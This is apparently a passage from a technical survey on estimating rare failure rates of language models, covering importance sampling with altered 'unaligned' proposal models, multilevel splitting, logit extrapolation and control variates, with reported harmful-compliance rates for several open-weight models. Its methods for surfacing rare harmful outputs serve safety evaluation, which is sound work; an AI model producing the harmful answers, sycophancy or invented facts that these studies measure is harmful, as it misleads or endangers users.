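Angell and colleagues choose from a family of altered models with three settings: the strength of the alteration, the share of the target model in token-level mixing, and the point at which the target model takes over and finishes the response. After that point the token ratios are all 1, so only the tokens before it affect the weight. A stronger alteration makes harmful responses more common but also makes the weights more uneven.

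They select the settings with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q*/q) under q*. Only the average of log q depends on the settings, and since q* = pf/μ, that average is proportional to E_p[f log q]. The evaluator can estimate it from a pilot sample:

1. Draw k pilot responses, choosing the settings at random for each one.
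2. Judge the responses and compute the weight of each harmful one relative to the pilot's distribution.
3. For each candidate proposal q, compute (1/k) Σ w f log q(y).
4. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

Step 3 needs no new responses, because each candidate only has to score the existing ones. Angell and colleagues ran the selection on 10% of their queries and then used a single proposal for the full set. For every model they tested, this proposal had a lower mean squared error than alternatives with other alteration strengths.

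The method can only protect against failures that appear in the pilot. In the example with stories, the ideal proposal consists of 10% outright answers and 90% stories. The average log-probability over this mix is −1.0 under the even proposal and −8.5 under the uneven one, so the method correctly picks the even proposal. If the pilot contains only outright answers, the averages become −3.0 and −0.7, and the method picks the uneven proposal.

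Owen gives an example of this error in which two independent quantities each follow a standard normal distribution, and a failure occurs if either exceeds 6. After ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the cross-entropy search has moved towards one of the two failure regions and missed the other, so its estimate of the failure probability is about half the true value. When a failure requires both quantities to exceed 6, there is only one failure region, and the search works.

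If the pilot contains no failures, every candidate scores zero. The usual remedy is to start with an easier threshold and raise it in stages. This requires a graded score that shows how close a sample came to failing, which a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide.

### Harmful answers from five models

Angell and colleagues applied the method to five open-weight models, using the same 313 harmful queries as before, none of which contained jailbreak tricks. Llama-3.1-8B was not the only model that gave far more harmful answers under repeated direct sampling:

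| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, most probable response only | Queries with at least one in 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of the models can depend on the sample size. With up to about 1,000 responses per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with larger samples it gave them to more.

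They then estimated each query's failure probability by importance sampling. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, such as 500 for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, each tested on 20 ordinary but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

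The weak point is the reference estimate, which is imprecise when failures are rare. With 10,000 direct samples, the lowest observable rate above zero is 1 in 10,000, or a single harmful response. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, a range of more than 200-fold. At these rates, an importance-sampling estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be consistent with the reference.

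The comparison also left out queries for which direct sampling found nothing harmful. These were 26% of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, and importance sampling should be most useful for them. Leaving them out also biases the reference values of the remaining queries upward. A query with a true probability of 1 in 20,000 has a 39% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its reference value is at least twice the true probability.

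The results therefore support the method for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and, less firmly, 1 in 10,000. They provide no check on much smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion that Angell and colleagues report for one query to Phi-4.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested their method, Iterative Unalignment, on 319 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as about 1 in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a given token somewhere in a response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They could estimate the reference probability of such an event accurately without ever observing it. For each ordinary response, they added up the probabilities that the model gave the token at each position, stopping once the token appeared. If those probabilities were 2, 1 and 3 in a billion, the sum would be 6 in a billion. On average, this sum equals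 the probability of the event. With about a million responses, the reference for an event with probability 1.1 in a billion had a relative standard error of 1.3%. Counting occurrences would have taken about 100 billion responses to reach 10%.

The proposal is a copy of the model, trained with a reward for a signal related to the failure and a penalty for departing from the original model. The signal doesn't have to define the failure. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, for instance, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. A signal that is too narrow is worse than one that is too broad, because a broad signal wastes samples on harmless outputs, while a narrow one produces a proposal that gives some failures too little probability.

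Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by repeating each estimate many times and taking the 95th percentile of |log10(estimate/true value)|. A result of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value. They avoid the mean squared relative error because it penalises underestimates too little. An estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81, while one ten times too low has an error of 0.81. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, although its logarithmic error is infinite.

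In 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million to within a factor of ten. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. When training the proposal is included, the method was on average about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling. It remained more than 800 times as efficient at all three response lengths and every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted.

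The 800-fold figure has several caveats. GPT-2 Small has only about 120 million parameters, and the training signal was the probability of the token that defined the event. The strictest accuracy level in the averages was a factor of about three, which is much looser than a 10% standard error. Training also takes as much compute as about 46,000 direct samples. Direct sampling can get within a factor of ten with about 3/μ samples, just enough to make a count of zero unlikely, so training saves compute only if the event is rarer than about 1 in 15,000.

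The savings were smaller for events that required three particular tokens in a ten-token response:

| Event | Probability | Reduction in samples | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens in a set order | 1 in 10,000 | 113× | 0.4× |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.2 in a million | 2,090× | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order | 8 in 100,000 | 58× | 0.6× |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 196× | 11× |

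A saving below 1 means direct sampling would have been more efficient. Events in any order are harder because the proposal has to cover all six orders. A harmful answer can take far more than six forms, so these results are probably a better guide to safety evaluations than the single-token ones. The method also worked on Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters, though with generally larger errors.

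Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with the one from Angell and colleagues, which needs observed failures to tune the proposal. Finding those failures is already most of the difficulty when the failure rate is 1 in a billion. They tested versions of their own method that made simpler changes to the model, such as adding one fixed vector to its internal state. These versions lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened, which suggests that a proposal needs some flexibility to raise the probability of many kinds of failure evenly.

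### Sampling over inputs

A model that always picks its most probable token has only one response to each prompt, so all the randomness comes from the prompts. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case with three small transformers of one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes the model choose a given token, using eight input distributions and tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

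They tested two forms of importance sampling. The first treats each position in the input separately and makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the target token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. The second scores the whole input x by the target token's logit M(x) and uses the proposal

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T),

where T controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. It can exploit combinations, such as a model that produces the target only when the last two tokens match. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

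The normalising constant of the second proposal is unknown, so Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same samples. The resulting estimate, Σ f exp(−M/T)/Σ exp(−M/T), is self-normalised with weights exp(−M/T). They found that how they estimated the constant made little difference, because most of the error came from elsewhere.

Other methods don't need to find any input that triggers the target. The best one tested splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 inputs yield about 4 billion artificial combinations. It assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling beat it on average, but can't work in some cases. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly search for an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the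 output as random.

The ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that allows estimates of zero and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

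Their own method is based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If nine stages in a row each have a 10% chance of success given success in the previous stage, the overall probability is 0.1^9, or 1 in a billion. The procedure needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event:

1. Draw a population of samples and score them.
2. Set a threshold that some of the samples reach, and record the share that reach it.
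3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the samples reach the event, then multiply the recorded shares.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, had noted that splitting could be adapted to this problem but would still require a search for inputs that trigger the target. Parulekar and Liu avoid that search by applying splitting to the model's internal activations instead of to text. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

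With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. The recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer overestimates.

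Splitting introduces its own error because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also noisy. At a probability of 1 in a billion, they are based on about four expected occurrences, so their relative standard error is about 48%.

These methods are still far from being able to estimate a failure rate in deployment. Both studies used very small models, single-token outputs and inputs made of independent random tokens. Independence makes p(x) easy to calculate, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a real user prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second model, which would at least give each one a known probability.

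### Extrapolating from an altered model

Logit path extrapolation uses an altered model but no importance weights. It blends the logits of the original and altered models in varying proportions, measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and plots the logarithm of that rate against the original model's share of the blend. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the points lay close to a straight line wherever the rate was below about 50%. Extending the line to a share of 100% gives an estimate of the original model's compliance rate, even if that model never complied in the sample.

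The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling. However, importance sampling used the fully altered model as its proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation would beat importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal.

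Self-normalised importance sampling did worse than the plain version. This is what the theory predicts for a proposal that complies with nearly every request.

The test checked how well the estimates sort requests, which is easier than estimating a rate. It measured the chance that a request from the first group receives a higher estimate than one from the second. This depends only on the order of the estimates, so the result would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a failure rate obtained in this way is accurate enough to report.

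Extrapolation can also miss failures that the altered model doesn't share. In the earlier example, suppose the altered model gives harmful answers outright and never in a story. The blends with high failure rates would produce mostly outright answers, and extrapolating from them would give a rate of about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is ten times higher because of the stories. Drawing more samples from the same blends would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Importance sampling from a proposal that makes stories unlikely has the same problem in small samples, but as long as stories remain possible, a large enough sample will include them with the right weights.

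An evaluator with many prompts could use extrapolation to choose which to study further. They could then estimate the model's failure rates on those prompts by importance sampling, using a proposal that includes some responses from the original model.

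## Reducing variance with control variates and baselines

A control variate can often make the estimate more precise without more samples. It is a second quantity, measured on the same samples, whose true mean the evaluator already knows. If its sample average is too high, the sample is unrepresentative in a known direction, and the evaluator can adjust the estimated failure rate to compensate. The importance weights can serve as a control variate, since exact weights have a mean of 1. So can predictions of which outputs will fail, or scores from an inexpensive automated judge.

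### The correction and its best coefficient

Let Y be the quantity whose mean the evaluator wants, H the control variate and θ the known mean of H. With a coefficient β, the corrected estimate is

average of Y − β · (average of H − θ).

The term in brackets has an expected value of zero, so for any β fixed in advance the correction adds no bias. The variance is

[Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, H) + β² Var(H)]/n.

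This is a parabola in β with its lowest point at

β* = Cov(Y, H)/Var(H),

where the variance is (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n and ρ is the correlation between Y and H. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%, whether the correlation is positive or negative. Any coefficient between zero and 2β* gives some improvement. A coefficient beyond 2β*, or one with the wrong sign, makes the estimate worse than leaving it alone.

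### The weights as a control variate

As Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, point out, anyone with exact weights already has a control variate. Let A be the average of wf and B the average of w. With Y = wf, H = w and a coefficient b, the corrected estimate is

A − b(B − 1) = b + (1/n) Σ w(f − b).

On the right-hand side, b is a baseline. The evaluator subtracts b from every failure indicator, weights the results and adds b back at the end. Choosing a constant baseline is therefore the same as choosing the coefficient on the weights.

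The self-normalised estimate is one such choice. If the weighted residuals w(f − b) sum to zero, then b = Σwf/Σw. The last term vanishes, so the estimate is b itself. *Efficient Attention via Control Variates* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity to analyse a fast approximation inside language models.

Self-normalising therefore uses a coefficient close to μ. The best coefficient is usually something else:

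b* = (E_q[w²f] − μ)/(E_q[w²] − 1) = μ(w_F − 1)/(κ − 1),

where w_F is again the average weight of failures in deployment and κ is E_q[w²]. It equals μ only if w_F = κ, as happens when the weights are unrelated to failure. If the evaluator has oversampled failures, w_F is usually below 1 and the best coefficient is negative.

In the earlier population with two types of output, the failing type has wf = 0.2 and w = 0.2, and the other has wf = 0 and w = 1.8. The variance of w is 0.64 and its covariance with wf is −0.08, so the best coefficient is −0.08/0.64 = −0.125. Self-normalising uses a coefficient of about 0.1, which has the wrong sign, so it raised the variance constant from 0.01 to 0.0324.

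With the best coefficient, a failing sample contributes 0.2 − 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 and a harmless one contributes 0 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. Both equal the true failure rate, so the variance is zero. This happens only because there are two types. Their weights average 1 only if each type makes up half of the samples, so the weights alone are enough to calculate that the failing type makes up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of deployment.

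The result is more ordinary if the harmless type is split into two types, one making up 80% of deployment and the other 10%, with each accounting for a quarter of the samples. Their weights are 3.2 and 0.4, and the failing type is unchanged. The variance of w rises to 1.62, the best coefficient moves to −0.049, and ρ² falls from 1 to 0.40.

| Variance constant | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|
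| Plain estimate (b = 0) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Self-normalised (b ≈ 0.1) | 0.0324 | 0.0422 |
| Best coefficient | 0 | 0.0060 |
| b = −0.125 | 0 | 0.0153 |

In the last row, with three types, the coefficient −0.125 has the right sign but is more than twice the best value, so the corrected estimate is worse than the plain one.

The saving can be much smaller when failures are rare. Suppose failures make up 10% of the samples and have equal weights, and the effective sample size is 10% of n. Then ρ² is about 1/81, so even the best coefficient removes only about 1% of the variance. Most of the variation in the weights comes from successes, which contribute nothing to the plain estimate.

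### Estimating the coefficient

The best coefficient depends on unknown averages, so the evaluator has to estimate it, usually by fitting a straight line to wf as a function of w. The line's slope is the coefficient, and its height at w = 1 is the estimated failure rate. Failure and success rates estimated this way add up to 1, as they do with self-normalising. But regression can give some samples negative weights, which self-normalising does not, so a small sample can produce a negative failure rate.

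Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, compared the three estimates on a simple rare event, a standard normal variable exceeding 2.326, which has a probability of 1%. The proposal was a normal distribution centred on 2.326, alone or mixed with samples from the target. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points over 2,000 repetitions with 40 samples each:

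| Share of samples from the target | Plain | Self-normalised | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Direct sampling would have had an error of 1.57 points. Regression never did much better than the plain estimate, and without any samples from the target its error was nearly twice as large. Hesterberg also simulated an electricity company's oil shortages, which had a probability of about 0.3%. With the better of two proposals, the plain estimate was 55 times as efficient as direct sampling, the self-normalised estimate 50 times and regression 58 times. For the expected total cost, which is not the probability of a rare event, the plain estimate was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, while regression was 2.9 times as efficient. Hesterberg recommends the plain estimate for small probabilities and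 regression for most other quantities.

Regression is more useful when failures are common or when the evaluator did not choose the proposal. Kouw and colleagues used the importance weights as a control variate when selecting a setting for a classifier trained on unrepresentative data. Across 100,000 simulated data sets, the control variate made almost no difference on average. In the 10% of data sets with the most variable weights, the ordinary weighted method chose much worse settings, but the version with the control variate did not.

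### Adaptive normalisation

Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, reach nearly the same estimate by asking what to divide Σwf by. They study the family

Σwf / ((1 − λ)n + λΣw),

which Trotter and Tukey had suggested in 1954. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain estimate and setting it to 1 gives the self-normalised one. In large samples, a given λ has the same effect as a coefficient of λμ on the weights, so the best λ is b*/μ. It need not lie between 0 and 1: it is −1.25 in the two-type population and about −0.49 with three types.

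The best λ depends on μ, which is the quantity the evaluator is trying to estimate. Khan and Ugander found in simulations that plugging in the plain estimate of μ once can give a result worse than the plain estimate. They therefore alternate, using each new estimate of μ to improve λ and each new λ to improve the estimate. The process converges to a simple formula:

A + ĉ(1 − B), where ĉ = Σ w(w − 1)f / Σ w(w − 1).

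They prove that its large-sample variance, including the noise from estimating λ, is never higher than that of either standard estimate. It is lower unless one of the two already uses the best λ.

The formula is the weights-as-control estimate with the coefficient estimated slightly differently. Khan and Ugander call the difference minor, which is true for the surveys they study. There, a person's weight is 0 if the survey misses them and at least 1 if it reaches them, so w(w − 1) is never negative. Importance weights often lie between 0 and 1, where w(w − 1) is negative. If eight of ten samples from the two-type population are failures, the formula gives a failure rate of −22%. If nine are failures, the denominator of ĉ is zero and the formula gives no answer. Ordinary regression gives exactly 10% in both cases, so it is safer for importance sampling.

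### The price of fitting on the same samples

Fitting the coefficient on the same samples as the estimate, rather than fixing it in advance, adds a bias of order 1/n. Hesterberg's formula puts this bias at about −0.011/n in the three-type population, compared with 0.242/n for self-normalising. At n = 100, the bias from fitting is about 1% of the standard error. Like the bias from self-normalising, it matters mainly when an evaluator averages many estimates from small samples.

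He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, note that fitting the coefficient on separate observations eliminates the bias. An evaluator can split the sample in half, fit a coefficient on each half, apply it to the other and average the two results. In a large sample, an imprecise coefficient raises the variance only slightly, because the variance is nearly flat around its minimum.

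Estimating the coefficients of control variates adds variance, and the increase grows with the number of controls. For roughly bell-shaped data, fitting K coefficients on n samples multiplies the variance by about (n − 2)/(n − K − 2). With 50 samples, six controls raise it by 14%, which a modest correlation would offset. Thirty controls multiply it by 2.7, so they have to explain more than 60% of the variance before they improve the estimate at all. Data on rare failures are far from bell-shaped, and 1,000 outputs with five failures can support very few coefficients. An evaluator who tries many sets of controls and keeps the one with the smallest error bar is also overfitting, even if each set is small.

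### Baselines that depend on the prompt or response

A constant baseline treats every output as equally likely to fail. A better baseline m predicts failure from the prompt, or from the prompt and response together. Using it in place of b gives the same form of estimate as combining prompt weights with predictions:

average of m in deployment + (1/n) Σ w(f − m).

Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the predictions. If the weights are exact and the prediction is fitted on other data, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the prediction is.

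Suppose m is 0.9 for the failing type and 0.02 for the harmless type in the two-type population. Its average in deployment is 0.108, which is higher than the true failure rate of 0.1. The weighted residuals are 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 1.8 × (−0.02) = −0.036. Their average is −0.008, and adding it to 0.108 corrects the estimate to 0.1. The variance constant is 0.0008, compared with 0.01 for the plain estimate.

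The second term can also be self-normalised. A constant baseline then has no effect, because the estimate subtracts it and adds it back. A baseline that varies can help a great deal. In the same example, it gives a variance constant of 0.0005, while no proposal could get below 0.0324 without a baseline. The limit is lower with a baseline because it depends on the spread of f − m, which is much smaller than the spread of f around its average. A good baseline is therefore another way to get below the limit on self-normalised estimates, provided the evaluator can find the average of m in deployment.

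If m depends only on the prompt, this average needs only a sample of deployment prompts, without responses or judgements. But such a baseline can't predict which of several responses to the same prompt will fail. Let r(x) be the probability of failure on prompt x. Under direct sampling, the variance of f is

E[r(1 − r)] + Var(r),

and the best prompt baseline, m = r, removes only the second part. At an overall failure rate of 1%, its value depends on how concentrated the failures are:

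| Pattern of failures | Variance removed by a perfect prompt baseline |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 0% |
| 10% of prompts fail 10% of the time | 9% |
| 2% of prompts fail half of the time | 49% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 100% |

Real predictions will remove less variance than this. A baseline that also uses the response can remove more, but estimating its average in deployment requires responses from the deployed model. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the doubly robust estimate was no better than judging such responses directly.

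When an evaluator has several responses to each prompt and exact response weights, they can compute each response's baseline from the others. With ten responses, the baseline for each one can be the self-normalised estimate from the other nine. This baseline adds no bias because it doesn't depend on the response it is applied to, whereas an estimate from all ten would add bias.

Khan and Ugander also apply adaptive normalisation to the correction term of the doubly robust estimate. The normalisation does not change the large-sample variance if the predictions and weights both improve quickly enough with more data. In their simulations, it reduced the error in samples of practical size.

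### Mixture components as controls

An evaluator who samples from a mixture of proposals gets additional control variates without any new judgements. Let the mixture be q_α = Σ α_j q_j. Each component is a probability distribution, so the ratio q_j/q_α has a mean of exactly 1 under the mixture. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ [f p − Σ β_j q_j]/q_α + Σ β_j,

where the outer sum is over samples and the others are over components. Owen computes it as a regression of wf on the ratios minus 1, with the intercept as the estimate. The ratios always satisfy Σ α_j q_j/q_α = 1, so one of them is redundant and the evaluator drops it.

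These controls repair a weakness of defensive mixtures, which is that the samples from deployment only add noise if the proposal is already excellent. With the ideal proposal q* = pf/μ as a control and μ as its coefficient, pf − μq* is zero for every sample, so the estimate is exactly μ. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample*, prove that this holds whatever distribution the samples come from. In practice, using a mixture component close to q* as a control removes most of the added noise.

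Owen and Zhou proved the general guarantee in 2000, and He and Owen prove it for a second version of the estimate. If σ_j²/n is the variance of the plain estimate with n samples from component j, then with the best coefficients

variance ≤ the smallest σ_j²/(α_j n) among the components.

The estimate is at least as precise as one that uses only the best component's samples, and the evaluator doesn't have to know which component is best. With J components in equal shares, the variance is at most J times what it would be if all n samples came from the best component. If J is large, the evaluator can use He and Owen's method to improve the shares with a pilot sample.

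The guarantee is weak when no single component covers every kind of failure. For example, the model that gives harmful answers either outright or in a story could be sampled with an equal mixture of two proposals. One produces outright harmful answers half the time, the other produces harmful answers in stories half the time, and each leaves the other kind of failure as rare as in deployment. Relative to μ², the variance constants of the two proposals are 8,999 and 1,001, so the guarantee only bounds the mixture's constant at about 2,000. The actual constant is 2.3 even without controls. Nearly all of the benefit here comes from the mixture itself. The controls matter more when one component is already very good.

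The method requires the exact probability of every response under every component, so each altered model has to score the responses of all the others. Scoring errors like those described for logged responses would also make the mean of the ratios unknown.

### When the constant is unknown

The weights can't serve as a control variate if the evaluator has only c·w, where c is an unknown constant, because the mean of c·w is c instead of 1. The same problem arises if scoring errors inflate the average weight, as they can for long responses. A correction that assumed a mean of 1 would adjust the failure rate as if this excess were due to chance.

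Weights built from category shares pose the opposite difficulty: B − 1 is always zero, so there is nothing to correct.

What remains possible with an unknown constant is a control variate h whose mean θ in deployment is known. The corrected estimate is

Σ w[f − β(h − θ)] / Σ w,

in which the constant cancels as usual. In many statistical problems, this is little help. Liu, Dellaportas and Titsias (2024), in *Variance Reduction for Independent Metropolis*, note that when the target is known only up to a constant, even the mean of x itself is usually unavailable. Evaluators of language models are better placed, because they can estimate θ by running a cheap judge on many more outputs than people could label.

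### Cheap judge scores on every item

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, build a control variate from such scores. Their method, LACE, estimates how often a model is correct within each part of a benchmark, such as each level of difficulty. People label n items chosen at random from a pool of M, while automated signals are available for all M. For each part of the benchmark, the estimate is

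labelled accuracy − β · (average signal on labelled items − average signal on all items).

Suppose the model solves 8 of 20 labelled problems at the hardest level. The judge's average score is 0.70 on those 20 problems and 0.76 on all problems at that level, so the labelled ones were probably harder than usual. With a coefficient of 0.8, the estimated accuracy rises from 40% to 44.8% (40% + 0.8 × 6%). The judge's scores are far too high, but this raises both averages equally, so it cancels when we take their difference.

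Zhang and colleagues call this local centring. The method compares the judge only with itself at the same level, so a judge that is lenient on hard problems and strict on easy ones causes no bias. The coefficient can also differ between levels, since a judge may be informative about algebra but not about geometry. The estimate is exactly unbiased if the groups are separate and the coefficients are fixed in advance. When LACE fits the coefficients on the labelled items, it shrinks them towards zero to limit overfitting.

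The gain in precision depends on R², the share of the variance in correctness that the signals explain at that level, and on π = n/M, the fraction of items with labels. If σ² is the variance of correctness, labels alone give a variance of σ²/n. With the best coefficient, LACE gives

σ²/M + (1 − π)(1 − R²)σ²/n.

The first term is there because the pool is itself a sample. Dividing the variance from labels alone by this gives

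gain = 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²).

With 5% of items labelled and an R² of 0.6, the control variate reduces variance by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.6) = 2.3, so 100 labels give about the same precision as 230 would without it. Even with perfect signals, this factor can't exceed 1/π = 20, where π is the fraction of items labelled.

Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on eight benchmarks with 500 items each, using three models and 50, 100 or 200 labels. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied most of the six signals, which included average scores, comparisons with other models' answers and disagreement between differently worded judge prompts. Across the 72 combinations, LACE was between 2.73 and 11.03 times as efficient as labels alone, averaging 5.5 times. It was the best method in every combination, and the next best method averaged 2.6 times.

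These figures measure accuracy on the fixed pool of 500 items, whereas the gain formula applies to the wider population the items came from, so they don't test the formula. With 200 labels, π is 0.4 and the gain under the formula is at most 2.5, but the measured average was 5.4. For a fixed pool and separate groups, the ideal gain is 1/(1 − R²), so a gain of 5.4 suggests an R² of about 0.8. Putting that R² into the population formula gives a gain of only about 2. An evaluator who wants the failure rate in deployment is interested in the population, so should plan for the smaller gain.

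The comparison also shows that a control variate can easily fail. With 50 labels, four of the rival methods were less accurate than using the labels alone. One of them, LACE restricted to a single judge score, was 0.89 times as efficient as the labels alone, rising to only 1.18 times with 200 labels. Most of the benefit evidently came from combining several signals, so an evaluator with one judge score shouldn't expect a fivefold gain.

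### Correcting for a deployment mix

Zhang and colleagues also derive a version for benchmarks whose mix differs from deployment. It weights the items by category shares, as in post-stratification, and self-normalises all three averages in the LACE formula:

weighted labelled rate − β · (weighted signal on labelled items − weighted signal on all items).

Suppose the weighted failure rate among labelled outputs is 0.67%. The judge flags 0.9% of those outputs after weighting, but 1.2% of the whole pool. With a coefficient of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.67% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 0.82%.

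The best coefficient for the unweighted benchmark may be wrong for the deployment estimate, because an item's influence on the variance grows with the square of its weight. The deployment version therefore fits β with squared weights, so that the signals are most accurate where the weights are large. The gain formula is the same, except that R² is calculated from the weighted residuals.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for large samples but don't test it. The proof assumes that the weights are known and bounded, and that the benchmark and deployment differ only in their mix of categories. Uneven weights also leave fewer effective labels for fitting the coefficient, and even the ordinary version needs several signals to do well with 50 labels. Until someone tests it, an evaluator could repeatedly hide most of the labels in a fully labelled set and check whether the correction brings the weighted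 estimate closer to the full-label result.

### Judges and rare failures

The benchmarks measured ordinary correctness, and a judge explains much less of the variance when failures are rare. For a judge that either flags an output or doesn't,

R² ≈ share of failures flagged × share of flags that are real failures.

The second factor is usually the problem. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and with 5% of outputs labelled, the gain formula gives:

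| Failures flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The judge in the second row catches nine failures in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless output in 100. Using it as a control variate reduces variance only as much as collecting 8% more labels would, even though it would score very well on a balanced test. False alarms outnumber real failures among its flags by about 11 to 1, so the number of flags in a sample is only weakly correlated with the number of failures. The judge in the third row is hardly more useful, because it misses most failures, though it rarely raises a false alarm.

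The second judge is much more useful for choosing which outputs people should label. Suppose the pool is very large and flagged outputs make up 1.1% of it. If the evaluator sends 23% of the labels to flagged outputs and then weights the two groups by their true shares, the variance is about a sixth of what it would be with labelling at random. The remaining 77% of labels go to unflagged outputs because a tenth of all failures are there and each one has a large weight. With 10,000 labels, the evaluator would expect about 190 failures among the flagged outputs and fewer than one among the 7,700 unflagged ones.

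## Checking whether the sample is large enough for the weights

Importance weights can only reweight outputs that appear in the sample, so the sample size an evaluator needs depends on how far the proposal distribution is from the deployment distribution.

### A sample size from the Kullback–Leibler divergence

One measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average log-weight in deployment:

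KL = E_p[log w].

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the log-weight of a deployed output is usually close to its average.

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a new model differs from an old one by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response gives 10 nats, which requires about exp(10), or 22,000, samples. A 400-token response gives 20 nats, which requires about 485 million. To estimate the divergence, the evaluator has to average over the new model's responses, because averaging over the old model's would give a different divergence. The new model's responses don't need labels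 for this.

More precisely, suppose n = exp(KL + t) for some positive t. The average absolute error of the plain estimate is then at most

√μ · [exp(−t/4) + 2√P_p(log w > KL + t/2)].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the sample grows. The second is small only if deployed outputs rarely have unusually large weights, which is where the condition comes in. In the other direction, suppose n = exp(KL − t). For any δ between 0 and 1,

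P(average weight ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P_p(log w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

With too few samples, then, the average weight will probably be well below its true mean of 1.

The 200-token example meets the condition only loosely. Under the lognormal model used earlier for long responses, KL is σ²/2, so 10 nats corresponds to a σ of about 4.5, and an increase of one standard deviation in the log-weight multiplies the weight by nearly 90. In a sample of 22,000, only about one response would have a log-weight above 7.5, yet 71% of deployed responses would. With about 260,000 samples, the log-weight that only about one sampled response would exceed is higher, but 50% of deployed responses would still exceed it, so 22,000 is best treated as a minimum.

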